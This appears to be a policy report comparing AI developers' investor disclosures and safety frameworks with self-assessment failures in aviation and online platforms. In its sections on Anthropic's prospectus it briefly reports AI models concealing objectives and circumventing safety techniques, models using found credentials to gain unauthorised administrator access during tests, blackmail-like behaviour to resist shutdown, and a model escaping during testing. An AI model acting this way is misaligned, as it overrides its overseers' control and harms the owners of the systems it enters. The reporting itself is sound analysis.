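*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them, and that investors took the information into account. The risk factor section is therefore informative on average, though many entries could appear in any company's report.

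SEC staff review filings and write to companies whose entries are too vague. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies that didn't receive a letter also made their risk factors more specific after the SEC had written to an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. If AI developers respond in the same way, a letter to one developer could also improve other developers' filings.

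Research cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues shows that companies under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators intervened. Cybersecurity sections then grew longer, but researchers still disagree about whether they improved. The SEC has asked companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose AI risks specific to their own business, and support their claims about AI with evidence.

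### Many mentions of AI, few details

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. Many of them don't seem to regard AI as central to what they do. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse.

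The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or a rival with better AI, came up most often. Companies paid growing attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many entries were generic or gave no details of how the company would reduce the risk.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, measured how common generic text is in the annual reports of UK listed companies. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies, and graded each passage on AI risk.

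| Grade | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | Nothing specific to the company |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | The area of risk, but not how it would cause harm or what the company will do |
| Substantive | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date | The problem, the response and a deadline |

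The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports received the "substantive" grade, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk. That figure probably understates how many contain something useful, because Jaworski and Sutton graded each report by its most common kind of passage. A report with one substantive passage and five boilerplate ones would count as boilerplate. They also had only one person label the passages they used to check the language model.

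Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had already caused. The researchers checked by hand every passage the language model had flagged, because many were flagged wrongly. Most companies in the sample use AI but don't develop it, and many may have had no serious incident to report. Still, 643 reports in 2025 alone mentioned AI as a risk, so companies almost always describe AI harm as something that might happen.

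### Why companies acknowledge discrimination more often than misalignment

A count of mentions doesn't show whether companies mention the right risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, compared the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with those that experts consider most serious. It covered the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. For each company, the researchers collected an annual report and any other public documents they could find about its AI risks or AI governance, 539 documents in all.

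The researchers then checked each company against a list of 24 AI risks. A language model made the first classification, and a person reviewed every result. A company got credit for a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. One sentence admitting that AI can produce biased results would presumably have earned a company credit for the discrimination risk.

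Even by this generous standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies didn't acknowledge a single AI risk. For the largest 1,000, Saeri and colleagues estimate the figure at 62%, with a margin of eight percentage points either way. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements:

- discrimination
- weapons and cyberattacks
- fraud and scams
- loss of privacy
- the devaluation of human creativity.

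In a companion survey, 272 experts rated the same 24 risks. The risks they thought likely to do the most severe harm by 2030 included dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition that leads developers to neglect safety, and the concentration of power. Almost no company acknowledged any of these three. The experts also ranked the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and companies mentioned it often. But a bank that warns about AI-assisted hackers counts the same in this category as a company that discusses biological weapons.

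Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination in their filings, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The safety frameworks show nearly the opposite pattern. Most cover loss of control at least partly, and none of the six compared earlier has an entry for discrimination.

These percentages may rest on very few companies, because few of the world's largest listed companies build general-purpose models. If there were 13 such developers, for example, the percentages would represent eleven companies and two companies. The sample also leaves out unlisted developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that have written most about misalignment. Neither was publicly traded when the researchers drew up the sample in December 2025.

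The different audiences probably explain much of the reversal. Discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal, so it can lead to lawsuits and fines that matter to shareholders this year. No court has yet ordered a developer to pay for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. Developers wrote the frameworks mainly for governments and safety researchers, who had asked about catastrophes. A company can therefore include discrimination in its filings and misalignment in its framework without hiding either.

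The MIT evidence can't confirm this explanation because Saeri and colleagues combined annual reports with documents written for other readers. If audience were the only reason for the omission, developers should have acknowledged misalignment somewhere in that wider collection. Audience also can't easily explain why concentration of power is missing from both the frameworks and nearly all the documents in the MIT sample. The same is largely true of reckless competition between developers. To discuss either risk, a developer would have to describe its own conduct or success as the danger, which gives it an obvious reason to avoid the subject.

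An acknowledgement to investors can still be useful evidence about a developer's safety framework. A developer that warned shareholders about discrimination but left it out of its framework can't plausibly claim to have overlooked the risk, so it would have to defend the omission as a choice of priorities.

### When an omission from a filing is illegal

US law treats silence more leniently than half-truths. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements and also prohibits leaving out facts when the omission makes a company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that investors can't use this part of the rule to sue over silence alone.

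Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Its filings hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for the oil. Its share price fell sharply after it revealed that customers were giving up storage space. An investor argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the threat. The Court answered that breaking such a requirement wasn't enough, and that the investor had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. It compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

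A developer whose 10-K doesn't mention misalignment is less exposed to shareholder lawsuits than one that describes its alignment work in reassuring terms and leaves out a bad test result. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out something its rules require.

A warning can be a half-truth if the company describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed, reasoning that warning of a risk that has already occurred may mislead investors. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The memo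 makes this an unusually clear case of strategic omission because it records the consequences the company feared from disclosure.

The same court applied similar reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned investors that third parties might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The company argued that the misuse hadn't yet hurt its business when it gave the warning, but the court let the investors' claim proceed. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so there is no national rule. The appeals court's decisions still bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

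The law is stricter for a share prospectus, the document a company has to give investors when it sells new shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, even if it wrote nothing on the subject. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

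A company that leaves a required fact out of a prospectus can owe investors enormous sums. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose it had omitted a required fact, and the shares fell to $60 when the truth emerged. If every buyer kept the shares and sued, losses of $23 a share would total $22.5 billion, more than 22,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A real award would be much smaller, since many buyers would have sold and the company could try to prove that part of the fall had other causes. But the risk of a lawsuit is serious enough that lawyers read every line of a prospectus, while few people outside the company read a safety framework that closely.

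### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the form a company submits before it first sells shares to the public. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. A lawsuit would depend on the wording in force on that day, which may differ from the October wording that journalists quoted.

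The length of the risk section in Anthropic's filing is a poor measure of its candour. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section has 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing Meta made when it went public. But Jaworski and Sutton cite earlier research showing that US annual reports have grown longer and more repetitive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", although he adds that some parts matter.

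The table compares the main AI dangers in the October filing with those in Anthropic's safety framework. "2025 edition" means version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

| Risk | What Anthropic told investors | Anthropic's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop them | Listed |
| Cyberattack | People could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure | Partly covered (2025 edition) |
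| Misalignment and loss of control | AI systems could take harmful actions on their own, at scale | Listed |
| Manipulation | AI could try to manipulate people | Left out (2025 edition) |
| Concentration of power | AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries | Left out (2025 edition) |

The two documents agree most closely on weapons and misalignment, so Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern that Saeri and colleagues found among listed developers. It warned investors about misalignment in some detail. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company described its models as getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that its models write much of its code and do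 a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

The last two rows, on manipulation and concentration of power, are more awkward for Anthropic. It left manipulation out of its 2025 framework because the capability wasn't well enough understood, but still warned shareholders about it. The warnings mean that Anthropic considered both risks real enough to disclose to shareholders, who could sue it for leaving them out, while its framework made no commitment to the public on either.

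This difference doesn't prove strategic omission, because Anthropic could have learned more about both risks in the year or more between the 2025 edition and the prospectus. The warning that AI will concentrate power "within and between countries" also describes the whole industry, and doesn't address whether Anthropic's own leaders could gain too much. That question is relevant because the founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share, according to the registration statement. An independent trust limits that power because it can normally choose most of the board. Anthropic disclosed both arrangements to investors as matters of corporate governance, and a safety framework could treat them as evidence about concentration of power.

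### Past events and possible ones

Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from cases like Alphabet's. The company told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). If it had warned only about future circumvention, a shareholder could have pointed to any earlier failure and called the warning a half-truth.

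Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It separately acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, in some cases to resist being shut down.

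These disclosures set a useful standard for other developers. If OpenAI sold shares to the public and described its incidents in a prospectus, a gap between known and disclosed incidents as large as the one California alleges could expose it to section 11 claims, provided the missing incidents were material. That liability risk would give it a financial reason to settle on a definition of "loss of control" and count incidents carefully.

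Anthropic was vaguer about the largest risk. It wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", among others, that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers don't take proper precautions. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and "in the passive voice", and thinks the company plays down the danger considerably. Mills, by contrast, calls the filing "an unusually candid warning".

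Mowshowitz has a point about the wording. Investors can learn from it that some people are worried, but not whether the company agrees or how likely it thinks the danger is. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so investors can hardly claim that Anthropic hid his view. But "concerns have been raised" is a much weaker warning than a statement that the chief executive sees at least a one-in-ten chance of that outcome.

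Lawyers may have had a reason to prefer the vaguer version. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic warned shareholders that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The company thus told investors that speaking openly about AI's dangers is itself a financial risk. Economists include this cost of disclosure in their models of why companies withhold information, and here a developer acknowledges it. A company less committed to talking about AI safety might respond to the same risk by giving fewer warnings.

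### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti mainly criticizes Anthropic for listing harms only as possible costs to itself. In one of several examples in the October filing, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at another company could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, which "could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay quotes it. The people hurt in the accident matter in that sentence only because of how the public and regulators would react.

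A prospectus is supposed to describe risks to investors, so Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the harm its products could do to everyone else. His proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam from investigations, court cases and news and technical reports. The register ranks risks by severity and records who was harmed. His best example is the loss of skills among workers who rely too much on AI. By his account, Anthropic mentioned overreliance once and never mentioned deskilling.

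Some of his other examples are weak criticisms of Anthropic. One is a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged people, which Anthropic had nothing to do with. Another is the trauma of Kenyan workers who labelled toxic material, but the report he links to is about OpenAI. He also judges the prospectus against a register he created himself. But deskilling is a fair test, because Anthropic sells its models mainly for professional work. If staff at a hospital or software company can no longer check the output, their employer might eventually blame Anthropic, and the harm could then reach shareholders too.

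Anthropic has less excuse than most companies for considering only shareholders' interests. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served both. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Without waiting for a new law, the company could use these reports to cover harms that its prospectus and safety framework both leave out.

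Insurance alone is unlikely to make developers consider outsiders' losses, though financial markets might eventually do so. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. If nobody can insure the worst harms, no insurer will question the developer about them before selling it a policy. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, shareholders lose the same amount however much worse it gets. A prospectus can warn them of a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic, but they have no financial reason to care how many people it would kill.

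### Developers inside larger companies

Anthropic is also unusual because almost all of its business is AI. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Ortutay found that SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, well under half the length of Anthropic's risk section. Comparing these lengths isn't a fair measure of xAI's openness, because SpaceX also has to warn investors about rockets and satellites.

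The size of an AI developer's parent company affects what the parent has to disclose about AI. A $1 billion loss would be a disaster for a developer worth $5 billion, but it would be 0.1% of the value of a parent worth $1 trillion, which could more easily argue that investors wouldn't care. Alphabet could say the same of a loss at Google DeepMind. Judges and regulators also consider factors other than the amount of money, so a scandal that threatens a company's reputation can be material even if the direct loss is small. Still, a risk that a stand-alone developer must disclose could lawfully be left out of the filings if a much larger company bought the developer.

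## When self-assessed compliance failed: Nimrod, the 737 MAX and online platforms

Like AI developers, aircraft manufacturers and online platforms write documents that others use to judge the safety of their products. After several of those documents proved inadequate, investigators read internal records and questioned the people involved. Outsiders have rarely had that access at an AI company, so the aviation cases in particular offer better evidence of motive than published AI frameworks do.

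### The hazards BAE Systems left open

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Helmand, Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official review of the loss, published in 2009. Leaking fuel, not enemy fire, had caused the blaze by igniting on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave told a conference on nuclear safety in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

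The Nimrod's safety case relied on a log of the aircraft's hazards. According to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. BAE did the first two phases of the work, and the ministry was both its only customer and the body that had to accept the result.

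Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of the hazard log. When BAE finished, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards had unfinished work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups. BAE had listed the danger that destroyed the aircraft but hadn't properly assessed it.

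Haddon-Cave found that BAE misled its customer at handover meetings in 2004. Its staff gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that they had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open. Many of those hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

QinetiQ was meant to check BAE's reports on the Nimrod but supported the sign-off without reading them. The officer who signed for the ministry had also failed to check the work carefully, according to the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The ministry's team then took over the open hazards and rated one of them, H73, as tolerable. The article compares the case to that of a butcher whose hygiene plan ignored the bought-in products that later caused an outbreak, a gap his inspectors also missed.

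Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Complacency probably did the most damage. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE hid that its work was incomplete, and it had an ordinary commercial reason, because a customer may refuse to accept unfinished work. Haddon-Cave didn't accuse anyone at BAE of understanding what H73 could do and hiding it.

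In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the teams that buy and operate the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for dangers instead of assuming there were none. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his principles for them, including keeping them succinct and writing them in-house. In its current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the Ministry of Defence tells staff not to delete hazards from a log. If a hazard no longer matters, they close and mark it so that later readers can still see it.

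### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

On 8 March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift.

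A Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor.

Boeing wrote a safety assessment of the MCAS software. For each way the software could fail, the company had to rate the consequences and show that the failure would be rare enough. Boeing then redesigned MCAS during flight testing in 2016.

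| Feature | MCAS in the original assessment | MCAS on the finished aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| When it could activate | At high speed | At low speed too |
| Furthest it could move the tail surface in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What triggered it | A steep nose angle and a strong g-force | At low speed, the nose angle alone |
| Repeated activation | Not considered | Possible each time the pilots corrected it |

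MCAS could now move the tail more than four times as far at each activation. Two activations that the pilots didn't counter would move the tail roughly to its physical limit.

An international panel of regulators examined how this happened in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification documents to match the new design. Boeing had also described MCAS in fragments to separate FAA groups, so FAA staff had trouble seeing what the whole system did. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported the panel's conclusion that the FAA couldn't properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details.

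Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but key certification engineers didn't. That makes it less likely that Boeing was hiding the redesign from the whole agency. It looks more like the assessment was outdated because nobody in a large programme was responsible for keeping the description of MCAS current.

The assessment also relied on Boeing's optimistic assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing never gave the FAA that result, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on the crashes. This omission is harder to excuse than the outdated figures, because the assumption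 about pilots' reactions determined how dangerous an MCAS failure would appear.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the congressional report, which is harsher in tone than the panel's and describes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. But it also quotes extensively from internal emails and minutes that the regulators on the panel hadn't published, and these matter most for judging the next omission.

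### What Boeing left out of the manuals

Boeing left MCAS out of the manual that airlines gave their pilots. It had a financial reason to do so. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on every MAX, or $100 million on an order of 100 aircraft, if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA was more likely to require that training if it regarded MCAS as an important new system.

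Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS as early as 2013. The minutes of one meeting record the concern that emphasising it as a new function could mean more certification work and training. The group proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function and using the name MCAS only internally. A Boeing employee who checked designs for the FAA agreed.

In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA agreed. Its training staff believed that MCAS operated only in high-speed conditions that airline pilots would almost never meet. That November, Forkner found in a simulator that MCAS also operated at low speed, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the training material.

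Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. Courts and prosecutors therefore never settled how far up the company the deception went. But the incentive was the company's, and the 2013 minutes show that its employees understood it.

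The Lion Air pilots had to fight MCAS, a system their manual didn't describe. Boeing told airlines about it after the Lion Air crash, and a second 737 MAX crashed anyway, so describing MCAS in the manual wouldn't have been enough to make the design safe. But it would have given thousands of pilots and their airlines a reason to ask about the system before the first crash.

### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

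The FAA allows manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid these people, and the 2019 panel found signs that the company had put some of them under "undue pressures". In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the congressional report, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had perceived such pressure. Some of the employees with this authority knew about the ten-second simulator result, and none told the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) also reported the panel's finding that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design.

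Delegation is defensible because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself, and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded that the certification system was effective. Flying on American airlines had also become very safe under that system.

The weakness was in how the FAA decided what to delegate. It kept the work that looked new or risky, but relied largely on Boeing to identify that work. Boeing's description of MCAS as a small addition to an existing function therefore affected both who checked it and what they would find. An AI developer has a similar influence over what officials examine when it decides which risks are relevant enough to report to the EU's AI Office.

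After the crashes, the FAA kept the MAX out of service for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and activates only once for each event. FAA (2021) treated MCAS's original reliance on one sensor and its repeated activation as two separate safety issues. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. Congress also gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may check designs on its behalf.

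Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in the 2021 settlement, but only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In 2022 Boeing paid another $200 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors about the safety of the MAX. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 settlement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request.

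### Risk assessments by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to write their own risk assessments. These platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year and take measures against them, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* explains. They must also do an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

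The Digital Services Act names the kinds of risk platforms must consider, including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and elections, and serious harm to users' physical or mental well-being. Each platform hires an outside auditor every year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Whether these duties apply depends on a platform's number of users, so it can't exempt itself through its own assessment, the way an AI provider sometimes can under the AI Act.

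#### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission asked to see the risk assessment that TikTok should have completed before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline.

The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, particularly for children who got past the age limit. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. The Commission made the promise legally binding and closed the case after 105 days, without a fine.

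The Commission never established why TikTok had no assessment ready. TikTok almost certainly realised that paying people to watch videos could lead them to watch too many, even if it thought the programme was too small to need an assessment under the vague "critical impact" test.

#### Temu

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, did submit an assessment, but the European Commission considered it poor (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also didn't properly examine whether its recommendation system, or the influencers it pays to promote products, made the problem worse.

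The Commission checked the assessment by having an independent organisation buy products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The press release doesn't give the percentages, and chargers and toys are obvious products to check for safety problems, so these results don't show how dangerous Temu's products are overall. But they were consistent with customs data and with earlier tests by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, which had found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of certain chemicals.

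*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that BEUC's complaint in May 2024 helped start the investigation. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment and no longer reflected its systems. A first attempt deserves some patience, but the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, by which time Temu knew what the regulator objected to.

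The Commission fined Temu €200 million for the inadequate assessment itself, so it didn't need to show that Temu had broken a promise. At the September 2026 exchange rate, the fine was about $228 million, 228 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

The Commission accepted Temu's plan for a better assessment in October. Temu has four months to produce an interim version, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). It must analyse risks specific to its platform and use reliable metrics to measure whether its countermeasures work.

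In November the Commission made a second finding against Temu, this time a preliminary one about the company's measures to reduce the risk. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but didn't prioritize them for physical checks.

#### Grok

X has been building xAI's chatbot, Grok, into its platform since 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got it to undress people in photographs, including children. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

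On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened its case against X. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), said the Commission would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features and whether it had submitted a report on those risks before deployment. TikTok appeared to have missed the same reporting duty with TikTok Lite.

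Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. X had to complete the first by August 2023, before Grok was released to the public, so her criticism applies only to the other two. She examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X could argue that Grok belongs to xAI and is a separate service. Vergnolle summarises her own forthcoming study in an opinion article, and no regulator has yet ruled on the point.

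X did assess the spread of child sexual abuse material in general. It called the area "highly adversarial" but considered its controls adequate and rated the problem a "low risk item". That rating might have been defensible for uploaded images, which platforms can often recognise from databases of known material, but it made much less sense once X had given its users a tool that produced new images on request.

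On 3 December 2026, the Commission's case was still open more than ten months after it began, and X had paid no EU fine over Grok. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 was for other failures, including its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is contesting that fine in court with the US Justice Department's support.

Other countries also took up complaints about the images. The UK regulator, Ofcom, is examining whether X carried out proper risk assessments, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in mid-October. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reported that the investigation covers whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the deepfakes broke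 Canadian privacy law, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing to investors. The estimate shows that the business could put a price on the risk once investors needed to know, but it came after the scandal, so it can't show that anyone at X had foreseen the harm. Clubic also reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still available on Grok's website that June, five months after xAI had announced restrictions.

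The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI will therefore have to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being, a risk that neither of its own safety frameworks covers.

### Concealed, outdated and missing assessments

These cases include several different failures, and the evidence of intent varies a great deal.

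| What was missing | Kind of gap | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| The number of hazards BAE hadn't finished assessing | Concealed from the customer | Strong: the official review found that BAE deliberately withheld it |
| The stronger version of MCAS in the safety assessment | Outdated | Weak: some FAA staff knew about the change |
| MCAS in the pilots' manual | Concealed from the FAA's training staff and from pilots | Strong: internal minutes and Boeing's own admission |
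| A prior assessment of TikTok Lite | Apparently not ready at launch | None published |
| Specific evidence about products on Temu | Present only in general terms | None published, though a low estimate suited the company |
| Grok in X's annual reports | Missing | Unknown while the investigations are open |

Both clear cases of concealment depend on evidence from inside the company. Someone who had read only BAE's final presentation or Boeing's manual could not have told a deliberate omission from an oversight. The evidence about the platforms may be weak partly because the law lets the Commission prove that an assessment is inadequate without establishing whether any omission was deliberate.

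Outdated assessments are probably the more common problem, and a company can benefit from one without planning to. The company saves the cost of redoing the work, and the old description is usually more reassuring than a new one would be. The omission becomes deliberate when someone learns that the description is wrong and lets the regulator keep relying on it. Boeing had reached that point by November 2016.

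A yearly deadline doesn't solve this. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission thinks Meta failed to learn from experience, though Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

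These cases don't show how often self-assessment fails. Investigators examined the Nimrod and the MAX because they had crashed, and other aircraft may have flown for decades with equally bad hazard logs. Most airliners that the FAA approved with the help of manufacturers' employees have also been very safe.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft engineering is mature enough that Haddon-Cave could say with confidence what a competent review of the Nimrod would have found. Engineers had known for generations to keep fuel away from hot surfaces. Nobody can say as confidently what a complete list of a new AI model's risks would contain. An omission is therefore weaker evidence of negligence by an AI developer than by BAE, at least until an incident makes the risk obvious. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, no developer can claim that a model escaping during testing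 is hard to imagine.

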